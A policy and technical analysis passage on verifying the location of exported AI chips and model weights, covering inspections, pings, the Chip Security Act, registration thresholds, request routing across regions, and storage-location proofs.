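Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of checking a chip's location that they think regulators could introduce within about a year. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the last column applies their descriptions to the hypothetical operator.

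| Method | Effectiveness | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Any site, before other checks |
| On-site inspection | High | Campuses, and small sites that fail a cheaper check |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Campuses, where one system can watch many chips |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Small sites |
| Random return requests | High | Large numbers of small sites |
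| Pings | High | Any site with internet access |

They recommend running pings continuously, using video as a further check, and sending inspectors only for high-risk exports or suspicious results. For a company with 200 inference sites, limiting inspections this way saves most of the 400 days of travel.

Inspectors can be deceived. Besides the replica servers in the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to collect the names and credentials of company representatives beforehand, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A better check is to have a running chip sign a challenge with its private key. A small site would also take fewer replicas to fake, with 125 servers needed to fill an inference site, compared with 12,500 for a campus.

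Video is easier to fake, since staff could show the auditor AI-generated footage of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the auditor make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras should digitally sign their footage, and each should be in view of another that would record any tampering.

### The Chip Security Act

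The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these methods. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Under a June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

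The bill offers a choice of mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would decide which to accept. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives lists periodic on-site audits or inventories and periodic certifications by American companies or their subsidiaries. Location verification is another option, and Avellar and Grunewald read the bill as allowing pings.

Audits suit campuses and offline sites, while pings suit inference sites that are online. Certifications are cheap and work anywhere, but they come from the company being checked. They make most sense for a large American company that would risk its export licences by lying. The hypothetical operator could certify 200 sites as easily as two, but the certificate would be equally weak evidence for all of them unless somebody checked a sample.

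Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. Rehman has no legal background, but the sampling calculations above support the point. An operator that knows which 20 sites an inspector will visit can remove chips only from other sites, or refill any empty ones before the visit.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a basic mechanism, and the March 2026 version gave it a year. Requiring stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for an assessment and up to two more before the requirement. The March version would let the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but would not require it to. Without that record, the department would have no complete list of chips from which to draw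 a random sample.

In July 2026 the bill was due to enter the Senate's version of the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version, and Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

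### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, disputes that they may be infeasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster recalls Nvidia's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own work on location software also suggest that the method is feasible. But "untested" is still largely fair, because nobody has published error rates for a large number of AI chips.

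Industry groups also complained in 2025 that tracking could cost too much. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, found that the requirements on companies would stay under the legal threshold for costly mandates. Spending $12.5 million a year on landmarks would be a small expense for chipmakers of Nvidia's size. Inspecting thousands of small sites could cost far more, so the industry's objection is stronger if regulators rely on audits.

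Tech Policy Press argues that getting useful security information from chip locations would require vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive checks. That is a reasonable description of what it would take to rule out every evasion, but supporters have a more modest aim. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would help officials identify suspicious activity and decide where to send their few investigators.

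Nvidia objects on security grounds that chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" these, but the passage it quotes doesn't ban them. It only says that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Still, pings need none of these features, and they give the verifier an approximate position without revealing the user's data. Some ordinary security risks remain, because software that answers outside servers can have bugs, and a database of chip locations would interest spies and thieves.

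China has its own objections. After the bill appeared in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes an embassy spokesman who said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. The spokesman was responding to all three chip bills, but the complaint applies better to the other two, which would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. A location check doesn't stop lawful sales, though it does make existing restrictions, which Beijing also opposes, harder to evade.

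Tracking could also drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer discusses this argument but notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and quantity. That limits the risk for now, but the risk would grow if Huawei caught up.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted in Transformer, doubts that location checks make sense unless the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, which weakens the case for tracking the hypothetical operator's chips in particular. But another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If Congress passes both bills, regulators will still have restricted chips to track.

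### A threshold of 16 H100s

The Chip Security Act applies to individual exported chips, whatever the size of the site. An agreement between countries might instead require owners to register groups of chips above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

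Sixteen chips is a cautious cutoff for an agreement about training. Sixteen H100s running at typical efficiency perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would need around 50 years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. An unregistered group of that size can't train a leading model alone, and an operator who wanted to train one secretly would have to connect a great many such groups.

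The same threshold would miss some inference sites. If registration starts above 16 H100-equivalents, a site with one or two eight-chip H200 servers can serve a trillion-weight model without registering. A regulator could lower the threshold to seven H100-equivalents, but as few as four newer chips could hold the same model.

A higher threshold means less paperwork but makes it easier to keep chips off the register. The table counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

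| Registration required above | Operator's registered sites | Operator's registered chips | Fewest sites that could hold 200,000 unregistered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 202 | 400,000 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 chips | 2 | 200,000 | 200 |
| 5,000 chips | 2 | 200,000 | 40 |

With a registration threshold of 1,000 chips, the operator's inference sites are just small enough to avoid registration, so it can leave half of its chips off the register without lying. With a threshold of 16, keeping the same number of chips off the register would take 12,500 sites, and buying and powering that many would be hard to conceal. But the lower threshold would also require many ordinary businesses to register. If the roughly seven million H100-equivalents outside Epoch AI's database were in groups of 20, their owners would have to register 350,000 groups.

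How the rule defines a group of chips matters as much as the threshold. If it counted only chips that share a fast network, an operator could turn a 1,000-chip site into 63 groups of 16 or fewer by changing the cables. Counting all the chips in a building would prevent this but would combine the servers of unrelated tenants. Counting all the chips that one company controls, wherever they are, would cover the operator's 200 inference sites at any of the three thresholds. But the regulator would need to know who controls each chip, which is hard to establish when companies rent from one another.

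## What does request routing do to evidence about location?

Ping-based location verification works only if the operator lets each chip respond to pings from a landmark server. Customers and outside researchers usually can't ping the chips. They can send requests to a chatbot's public address and time the replies, but the machine at that address is rarely the one that runs the model.

### From a phone in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Virginia

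Suppose a user in Kuala Lumpur sends a question to the hypothetical operator's chatbot. The request might travel like this:

1. The user's phone looks up the chatbot's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets a numerical address. The directory can give users in different countries different addresses for the same name.
2. The phone connects to a machine at that address, the network entrance, which is often in the same city.
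3. The entrance passes the request to a gateway, which checks the user's account and which model the user wants.
4. A load balancer looks for a replica with free capacity. All the replicas in Malaysia are busy, so it picks one in Virginia.
5. The chips in Virginia compute the answer, which returns to the phone through the entrance.

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur times a connection to the public address, the entrance may reply within 1 millisecond, which places it within 100 km at fibre speed. That limit is correct for the entrance, but the chips are about 15,000 km away. The operator doesn't have to cheat for this to happen, because the entrance completes the connection before the user sends the question.

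Many companies receive user requests through content delivery networks, which have machines close to users in many cities. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) points out that these networks can reduce delays but that the model still runs on remote infrastructure.

### Anycast: one address in many places

With anycast, several entry points share one internet address, and the network carries each user's traffic to one of them, usually one nearby. Hendriks, Betzer and colleagues report in *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2025) that fewer than 0.1% of internet addresses use anycast, but that these addresses serve a large share of traffic.

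Timing can reveal anycast because one machine can't be in two places. Suppose two landmarks 10,000 km apart both measure a round-trip time of 2 milliseconds to the same address. Each reply must have come from within 200 km of its landmark at the speed of light in fibre, or 300 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. No single site can be that close to both landmarks, so at least two sites must be answering. The same reasoning works whenever the landmarks are further apart than the sum of their distance limits. *A First Look at Anycast CDN Traffic* (2015) used this test on the 100,000 most popular websites and found 708 anycast addresses.

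A landmark with a wrong recorded position could produce a false contradiction. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) therefore checks the landmarks against the speed limit too, by timing their connections to servers with reported locations. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) adds a safety margin and treats a claimed location as impossible only if it breaks the limit by at least 50 km, or by 250 to 300 km where a position comes from published data-centre records. In the example above, the discs are more than 9,000 km apart, so neither margin would change the result.

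The largest set of discs that don't overlap gives the minimum number of sites. Hendriks and colleagues used 274 landmarks to test this method on nearly 14,000 blocks of anycast addresses. The table compares the average number of sites they found per block with the number of cities where each company says it has sites.

| Company | Sites found by timing | Cities the company lists |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 43 | 103 |
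| Cloudflare | 66 | 335 |
| Amazon | 49 | over 300 |
| Fastly | 13 | 79 |

Part of the gap may be real, since a company doesn't have to use every city for every address. But the method also misses sites. Two entrances 100 km apart usually look like one, and 274 landmarks can't reveal all 335 sites because each landmark contributes only one disc. The method works better on small networks. It found all six sites of one root server, a server at the top of the domain name system, but less than a quarter of the 325 sites of another.

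Even a perfect count would only give the number of entrances, which can be much higher or lower than the number of inference sites. A company with a single cluster in Virginia could rent entrances in 300 cities, and the hypothetical operator could serve its 200 inference sites through 20 entrances. A verifier who finds no anycast can't conclude that there is only one site either, because the directory may give users in each country a different address.

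### Server location verification

*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2016) presents a location check that web browsers can run without the website's help. The browser sends the site's IP address to a coordinating server, which looks up the site's supposed location in a database and chooses three landmarks around that location. The landmarks then time their connections to the site and to each other.

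The method tests whether the site lies inside a circle whose diameter joins two landmarks. A point is inside this circle if the squares of its distances to the two landmarks add up to less than the square of the distance between them. The method uses round-trip times in place of distances and subtracts 5 milliseconds from each landmark's time to the site to allow for slow local connections. The site passes if it meets this condition for any of the three pairs of landmarks.

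In a small test with 20 landmarks in North America, the method wrongly rejected 2 of 83 true locations, apparently because one landmark was very slow. It accepted none of 100 false locations, but the servers in those cases were in Europe, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, far from the landmarks, which made the false claims easy to spot.

Many websites keep copies on servers around the world, so the method needs a rule for choosing which server to check. In *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) check the first machine that accepts the browser's connection, which they call the "port of entry". The browser has to look up the address itself because the coordinating server might get the address of a different copy. The browser can also remember several verified locations for the same site and treat a new one as suspicious once the site has reached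 its allowed number of locations.

This suits the original purpose, which was to catch anyone posing as a bank or a university. A hospital could also use it to check whether its patients' data enters the chatbot's network in an approved country, but not to find out where the model runs.

Anycast causes a further problem, but the test avoided it by leaving out 11 universities whose websites used a cloud or content delivery network. Suppose two landmarks are 3,000 km apart, the round-trip time between them is 40 milliseconds, and each reaches a different entrance in 7 milliseconds. After the subtraction, the method compares 2² + 2² = 8 with 40² = 1,600, and the site passes. The claimed location could be in the middle of the circle, 1,500 km from both landmarks, with no server near it. A verifier can prevent this by testing for anycast first. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that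 arrives in 7 milliseconds must come from within 1,050 km, so one machine could not have replied to both landmarks that quickly when they are 3,000 km apart.

### Timing the answer

A verifier could time the chatbot's answer instead of the connection, since the answer has to come from the chips. But chips take much longer to produce an answer than a signal takes to cross an ocean. The usual measure is the time to first token. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of output, which is a word or part of a word.

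The table compares travel time with measured delays. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports the prompt-reading times, which are for an internal trillion-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran on eight H200s. The times for the two public models come from the testing company Artificial Analysis and are for the models' low-effort settings, which start answering soonest.

| Source of delay | Time |
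|---|---|
| Travelling 10,000 km by fibre and back | 0.1 s |
| Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 0.44 s |
| Reading a prompt of 128,000 tokens | 7.4 s |
| First answer token from Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.27 s |
| First answer token from GPT-6 Astra | 2.46 s |

A time of 2.27 seconds is useless as a distance limit, because light could travel to a point 340,000 km away and back in that time. Reading even the short prompt took about 35 times the 12.7 milliseconds allowed for ruling out Hainan when measuring from Kuala Lumpur.

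Comparing response times doesn't solve the problem, because they vary for reasons unrelated to distance. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) collected more than 900,000 first-token times for Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model, on Amazon's cloud. They sent prompts of fewer than ten tokens from seven sending regions to six receiving regions, in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Median times generally rose with distance. But for requests from London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceeded, was lowest when the request went to another continent.

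In the second round, Martin and Dogar also timed how long it took to open a connection. Because those times were stable, they attribute the slow answers mainly to queues for the chips. *Token Arena* (2026) finds that the 99th-percentile delay for the same model can differ tenfold depending on which company serves it and how. A customer whose answers suddenly arrive 100 milliseconds later therefore can't tell whether the provider has moved the work 10,000 km away or is just busy.

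An older test for whether a web server is behind a proxy also stops working with chatbots. The test compares the time to reach the address with the time to fetch a page. According to Abdou and van Oorschot, a large difference suggests that the page comes from a machine further away. With a chatbot, the difference is always large, even if the chips are in the same building as the server that receives the request.

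### Why operators send requests abroad

An operator can send a language model request to another continent with little effect on the total response time, because the model may need seconds or tens of seconds to finish an answer. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary web requests, which often take only tens of milliseconds to process. Sending a request to another region can add as much as 200 milliseconds, so companies usually handle web requests nearby.

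Sending requests abroad also saves money. Demand in each country peaks during the day, so an operator that keeps all requests local needs enough chips in every region for that region's busiest hour. In chat logs from five regions, Xia and colleagues found that demand varied by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6 within single regions but only 1.3 when the regions were combined. They calculated that reserving chips for the global peak instead of each regional one would cut costs by about 40%. In tests of their full system with up to 12 small replicas, the saving was 25%.

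The SkyLB system has a load balancer in each region. The domain name system directs users to the nearest load balancer, which uses a local replica of the model if any has room. Otherwise, it forwards the request to a load balancer in another region, which chooses the replica. If several regions have room, SkyLB gives priority to one that has already processed similar text, because the replica there may be able to reuse stored intermediate results. Two neighbours who ask the same question a minute apart could therefore get answers from different continents, depending on how busy the local chips are and what each user asked before.

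Routing can send a request to a different company as well as a different country. Li and colleagues studied AI Ping, a service that gives customers access to open models from 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. They estimated that choosing among providers for each request could reduce the cost of using one Qwen model by 38%. A customer of such a service may know which model handled a request without knowing whose chips ran it or where those chips were.

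### When two sites compute one answer

Some systems split a request between two replicas instead of sending it to just one. A model answers in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache. In decoding, it uses the cache to generate the answer one token at a time. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decoding needs fast memory, so different chips suit the two stages.

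The system in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reads long prompts at one site and sends the cache to another, which generates the answers. In the paper's example, the first site has 32 H200s and the second has 64 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The first site handles prompts with more than about 19,000 new tokens, which are roughly half of all requests. Sending the caches uses 13 of the connection's 100 gigabits per second. The researchers calculate that this setup could handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s at a single site, or about 15% more at equal cost. These figures come from a mathematical model based on measured speeds.

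In *PDD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related system on 344 H100s in one data centre and 256 H200s in another. Most requests go straight from prefill at the first site to decoding at the second. If the cache is so large that it would take several seconds to arrive, chips at the first site start generating the answer in the meantime. They then send the tokens they have produced, and the second site continues from there, so the user sees one continuous answer produced at two sites. In the test, the first site produced about 6% of all output tokens.

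Martin and Dogar's own system splits the work between a small model at one site, which guesses the next few tokens, and a large model at another, which checks the guesses. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) instead studies systems that divide the layers of one model among distant servers. Passing the intermediate result for a token between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds, a small part of the total time.

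In all of these systems, the computation has no single location. In Moonshot's example, the average prompt sent to the first site has about 44,000 tokens and the answer has 1,024. The first site processes about 98% of the tokens, but the second takes most of the time. Reading the prompt takes about two and a half seconds, based on interpolation between the measured speeds, while writing the answer takes about 26 seconds at the target speed of 40 tokens per second.

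A rule about location therefore must specify which steps it covers. For a hospital that must keep patient data in the European Union, both sites matter, because the cache contains information derived from the patients' records. An export-control agency would also want to know about both sites, because a Chinese company could use H200s in Malaysia to process prompts, which would be most of the arithmetic, and H20s in China to generate the answers.

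### Regional processing promises

Some cloud companies sell regional processing, promising to handle a customer's requests within a country or group of countries. If a company promises only to *store* data in the European Union, it may still send a prompt to Virginia for a few seconds to compute an answer. A promise to *process* data there should rule this out, but the contract needs to specify whether it covers the entry point, both stages of a split request and any backup site that takes over during a failure. "Europe" may also include countries outside the European Union.

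Keeping this promise reduces the provider's savings from sharing chips between regions and can slow answers for the customer. Martin and Dogar note that Amazon warns in its support documentation that it may restrict requests at peak times, and suggests using other regions. A London hospital that must keep its data in the United Kingdom can't follow that advice, so it has to wait in the local queue. The provider would be most tempted to break the promise at these times, although it could face lawsuits and lose customers if caught.

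The customer's evidence may consist of a contract, the name of the region it selected and the provider's logs. If a log records "Frankfurt" for every request, the customer cannot tell whether the software recorded where each request went or copied the customer's choice. An auditor can check whether the routing software follows the contract, which is better evidence than a log entry, but the audit covers only the software and settings that the auditor saw.

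Outside measurements can sometimes prove that a provider has broken a promise about data location. Hendriks and colleagues describe Hunter, a tool from 2024 that traces traffic to anycast addresses to check whether personal data goes where data-protection rules allow. Its developers had validated it on only two addresses from one company. If such a tool finds that a European customer's requests enter the network in Virginia, the data has left Europe wherever the chips are. But if the requests enter in Frankfurt, the provider could still be forwarding them to Virginia.

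### What the chips themselves have to show

Landmarks can locate entrances and detect anycast without the operator's help. But to find out where an answer came from, the customer needs evidence from the chips that computed it: a signed record showing which chips did the work and a location check on those chips.

A daily location check, separate from any request, is enough for most purposes because moving chips takes time. But the operator can send each request to a different replica, so every request needs its own record. The chips that handle a request could sign a short digital fingerprint of the prompt and answer with the same keys they use for the location checks. The customer could check the fingerprint against its own copy of the prompt and answer, and a verifier could look up where those chips were that day.

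A signature alone would not show where the answer was computed, because the operator could compute it in Virginia and have a chip in Malaysia sign the fingerprint. The chip would also need to show, through attestation, that it was running software that signs only answers generated on that chip. If two sites share the work, each has to sign for its own part, and the second site's record should identify the cache or tokens that came from the first. Otherwise, an operator could show the customer a valid record of the decoding in Frankfurt and leave out the prefill in Virginia.

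These records would suit customers better than regulators. A hospital knows which questions it sent, so it would notice if an answer arrived without a record. A regulator who receives 10,000 valid records from an operator cannot tell from them whether the chips answered another million requests without signing anything.

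## Can anyone show where copies of model weights are?

A verifier can get evidence that a copy of a model's weights is at a particular place, but nobody has found a way to show that there are no other copies. The main difficulty is that copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An inspector would find empty racks if the hypothetical operator had moved 1,000 chips out of Malaysia, but would find the same file on the same servers if it had copied its weights to another country.

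Copying is also fast. Sending a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so the operator could send out 108 copies between daily checks of the Malaysian site. An employee can also carry the weights out on a hard drive, without using a network.

An extra copy would be hard to notice among the legitimate ones. Whenever the operator releases a new model version, it sends a terabyte to each of its 200 inference sites, so one more transfer would add only 0.5% to the total.

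### Asking for random blocks

Evidence that a file is at a given place is easier to get. Most of the research was meant for customers who pay a cloud company to keep their files in a particular country. Peterson, Gondree and Beverly, in *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty*, suggest a check that works roughly like this:

1. Before uploading a file, the customer cuts it into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a short tag for each block.
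2. The customer uploads the blocks and tags, and keeps only the key.
3. Later, the customer asks the storage company for a few randomly chosen blocks and their tags, and times each reply.
4. The customer recalculates the tags. If they match, the blocks are genuine.
5. The customer converts the reply times into a distance limit, as a landmark does for a chip.

Because the choice is random, the company can't know in advance which blocks to keep nearby. If it has moved 1% of the blocks elsewhere, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one moved block. The company then has to fetch that block from further away, so its reply should arrive late. Each spare millisecond in the time limit lets the company keep the file about 100 km further away by fibre.

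The customer has to time the reply that contains the blocks. Peterson and colleagues warn that testing the file and the server's location separately would show only that an intact copy exists somewhere and that a server is within a certain area. That server might be relaying the requests to a machine in another country.

### Tests on stored files

In *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011) studied how customers could check that a storage company keeps copies of their files in several places. They tested their model with machines across the continental United States on PlanetLab, a research network. The model accurately determined which location of CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, was serving each machine.

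Working out which of a company's known locations holds a file is easier than finding a file that could be anywhere. *GoAT* (2021), a later paper by Maram, Bentov and colleagues, adds that the method fetches parts of files directly, which suits small files. It also says the method assumes ordinary network speeds, even between two data centres. That assumption would be wrong for the hypothetical operator, which has fast private links between its sites.

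*LoSt* (Watson, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2012) combines a location check with a proof of retrievability, which shows that the storage company still has the whole file. The company can combine many blocks into one short answer instead of sending them all. But according to Maram and colleagues, this scheme also assumes normal network speeds. It relies on the landmarks to check the proofs as well, so ordinary internet servers can't be used as landmarks.

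GoAT uses existing public servers that sign the current time as landmarks. The storage company asks a landmark for a signed timestamp. The signature, which the company can't predict, determines which blocks it must read. The company reads them, calculates a commitment (a short value that fixes its answer), and sends it to the same landmark for a second signed timestamp. If the two timestamps are close enough together, the blocks must have been near the landmark. The company can finish the slower calculations for the full proof later, and anyone can then check the proof.

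Maram and colleagues tested the timed part for a little over a week with ten landmarks, five in the United States and five in Britain. Rented Amazon servers in Northern Virginia and London stood in for the storage company. The best result came from a landmark 46 km from the Virginia server. The table shows how the time allowed for an honest reply converts to a distance.

| Allowance | Time | Distance added to the limit |
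|---|---|---|
| Signal travel over a slow connection | 1.4 ms | 140 km |
| Fixed network delay | 5 ms | 500 km |
| Processing by the landmark and the server | 3.5 ms | 350 km |
| Reading the blocks and calculating the commitment | 2 ms | 200 km |
| Total | 11.9 ms | 1,190 km |

Most of the distance limit therefore comes from allowances for slow equipment. The limits for the other nine landmarks ranged from about 1,400 to 5,800 km. These results are worse than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions limits as low as 500 km in one version and 1,000 km in an updated version, but the smallest limit in the earlier version's results is 1,187 km.

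All of these limits assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. If signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the smallest limit would grow to about 1,780 km. That would be just small enough to show that a file near a landmark in Kuala Lumpur was not in Hainan, about 1,900 km away. The other nine limits would be too large to show this.

The landmarks rarely rejected honest servers. One landmark rejected the Virginia server in 4 of 525 rounds, even though the server could retry up to 30 times, and the others never rejected an honest server. But the experiment did not include a company that tried to answer from a distant copy.

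### Do the tests work for a running model?

In these schemes, the party that makes the tags is not the party that stores the file. That works when a developer such as Anthropic checks a cloud company that hosts its model, but not when a regulator checks the developer, because anyone with the secret key can make valid tags for invented blocks. The regulator would have to make the tags itself or have someone it trusts make them, and either way the developer would have to show its weights to an outsider.

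A running model also keeps its weights in the chips' memory, but the tests assume they are on a disk. *Proofs of Data Residency*, by Dang, Purwanto and Chang, describes a test of whether a file is on a server's own drives. Each request asks for one 64-byte block, and the server does no calculation, so a dishonest company can't save time with a faster processor. With 300 requests over a network, the test would wrongly pass a cheating server less than once in 100 million audits. The error rates were even lower when the timing program ran in a protected part of the server's own processor.

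This works only if reading a block from another place takes longer than reading it locally. Dang and colleagues concede that the test would fail if the company claimed to use spinning disks but kept the file on faster flash drives elsewhere, with a private link fast enough to return blocks as quickly as a local disk would. They consider this unlikely for ordinary storage, but an operator running a model already has the fast memory and the private links. A spinning disk needs roughly 10 milliseconds to find a random block, and in that time a signal can travel 1,000 km by fibre and back. If the verifier allows enough time for a local disk, the operator can answer from the memory of a server 1,000 km away.

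The verifier should therefore require the operator to answer from memory. Measurements in *GoAT* suggest that this could save about 3 milliseconds, equivalent to about 300 km of distance. Calculating a commitment took about 1 millisecond for files of up to 16 gigabytes, which fitted in the test machine's memory, and about 4 milliseconds for files of 64 or 256 gigabytes, which didn't. None of these studies tested a file as large as a terabyte.

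Storage tests also take up space, because they usually add redundant data to a file so that the customer can rebuild it if a few blocks are lost. In the test by Dang and colleagues, redundant data and tags made the file 24% larger. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would grow from 1,000 to 1,240 gigabytes, which is more than the 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory in a server with eight H200s. The operator could leave out the redundant data, because a verifier who only wants to know whether the model is there can ignore a few damaged blocks. The tags alone would take about 30 gigabytes, which would reduce the server's capacity from 32 conversations to 24.

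Splitting the weights among several servers in one building should cause little trouble, since messages between the servers take a tiny fraction of a millisecond. Splitting them between countries is harder to handle. If half of the model's layers are in Kuala Lumpur and half are in Virginia, neither site has the whole file, and an honest server in Kuala Lumpur would answer half of the requests late. The verifier could test each half separately, but only if it knew how the operator had divided the model.

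The tests also work only on exact bytes. If the operator trains the model further, or stores each weight in half a byte instead of one, every block changes and the old tags no longer match. An honest operator could have new tags made for each version, although a company that updates its models often would need many. But a smuggled copy stored at half a byte per weight would not match the original either, even though it might work nearly as well.

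### Too few copies or too many

Storage customers mostly worry about losing their data. A company paid to store three copies of a file could keep only one and use it to pass checks on all three. Protocol Labs' *Proof of replication* (2017) introduced a kind of proof that prevents this by showing that each copy has its own dedicated physical storage. In Filecoin, a storage network that uses such proofs, the company must first encode each copy differently. The encoding is so slow that the company can't recreate a missing copy in time to pass a check.

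Maram and colleagues point out that one accident could still destroy all three copies of a file if they were on the same hard disk. They suggest checking where the copies are instead. If a file passes tests in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the three areas don't overlap, there must be at least three copies.

Both methods give a minimum number of copies, so they detect when a company keeps too few. A developer worried about theft, or a government worried about exports, needs a maximum, which neither method gives, because three tests can succeed whether there are three copies or three thousand.

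Better timing can't provide that maximum. Suppose all 200 of the hypothetical operator's inference sites pass every test, but an employee has also copied the weights onto a hard drive and put it in a drawer. The sites still have the same files and reply just as quickly, so no test of them can reveal the extra copy. The verifier can't test the hard drive, because it isn't connected to anything and the verifier doesn't know about it. Even a search of the employee's house might not show whether a copy exists, because an encrypted copy looks like random data.

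A location check on a chip avoids this problem only because the chip contains a key that nobody is supposed to be able to copy. The same kind of check can't work for weights, because the operator has to copy them into a new server's memory to run the model there.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only that at least one copy is at the tested place. They call tracking every copy, without complete control of the network, a "different and very hard problem". They were less worried about extra copies because they imagined a company that moved data abroad to save money, which would gain little by also paying to keep the original where it was. A thief of model weights, however, wants a second copy and has good reason to leave the first one alone. Storing a terabyte also costs very little compared with training the model.

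Laws about data differ in the same way. Some require companies to keep a copy within the country, while stricter ones forbid sending copies abroad. Maram and colleagues say that their method is enough for the first kind of law but that the second would also require trusted hardware. *Providing a Data Location Assurance Service for Cloud Storage Environments* (Noman and Adams, 2013) proposes a service that lets customers list places where their data must not be stored. Timed challenges can't confirm that a storage company has respected such a list.

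However, a hidden copy is not much use without hardware to run it, such as a server with eight H200s. The copy would matter much less if a verifier knew where all such servers were and what they were running. In practice, a thief could probably rent a server.

### Releasing the key only to approved machines

Since nobody can count the copies, a developer might try to make most of them useless. It would encrypt the weights and send only the encrypted file to the inference sites. Starting the model on a server would then involve four steps:

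1. The server's chips use attestation to show which chips they are and what software they are running.
2. A landmark checks that the chips are at an approved site.
3. If both checks succeed, the developer's key server sends the decryption key in a form that only those chips can read.
4. The chips decrypt the weights inside protected memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

A thief who copied the encrypted file would then be unable to run the model without the key. The verifier would only need to know which machines had received the key, rather than find every copy, and the key server would have a list of those machines. For the hypothetical operator, the list would contain up to 25,000 servers. If someone unplugged a server and shipped it abroad, it would lose the key and have to pass the location check again before it could run the model. Keys could also expire, so even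 a server that stayed on would have to repeat the check.

In 2016, NIST, the American standards agency, published work on keeping cloud computing tasks on servers within chosen national borders, which the IT Law Wiki summarises. The location check is the weak part of any such system. If an administrator types in a server's location, a wrong entry can let tasks run outside those borders.

Key release protects a developer well against the companies that host its model, but it gives a government much less protection against the developer, because the developer had the unencrypted weights when it finished training and could have kept a copy. To rule that out, someone would have to ensure that the weights never left protected hardware unencrypted from the first day of training, and that the developer could not release the key on its own.

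The scheme also needs stronger chip security than location checks do. A smuggler has to extract a separate key from every chip, but someone stealing the weights needs to break into only one approved server, because each server decrypts the whole model. An attack too slow and expensive for smuggling could therefore still be worthwhile for stealing a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that the protected computing features of existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

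### Limiting what leaves a site

Another approach relies on a model being much larger than its answers. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of questions and answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. They suggest this to prevent secret training runs, and think it would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site and monitoring. The same kind of limit would also slow the theft of weights because of their size.

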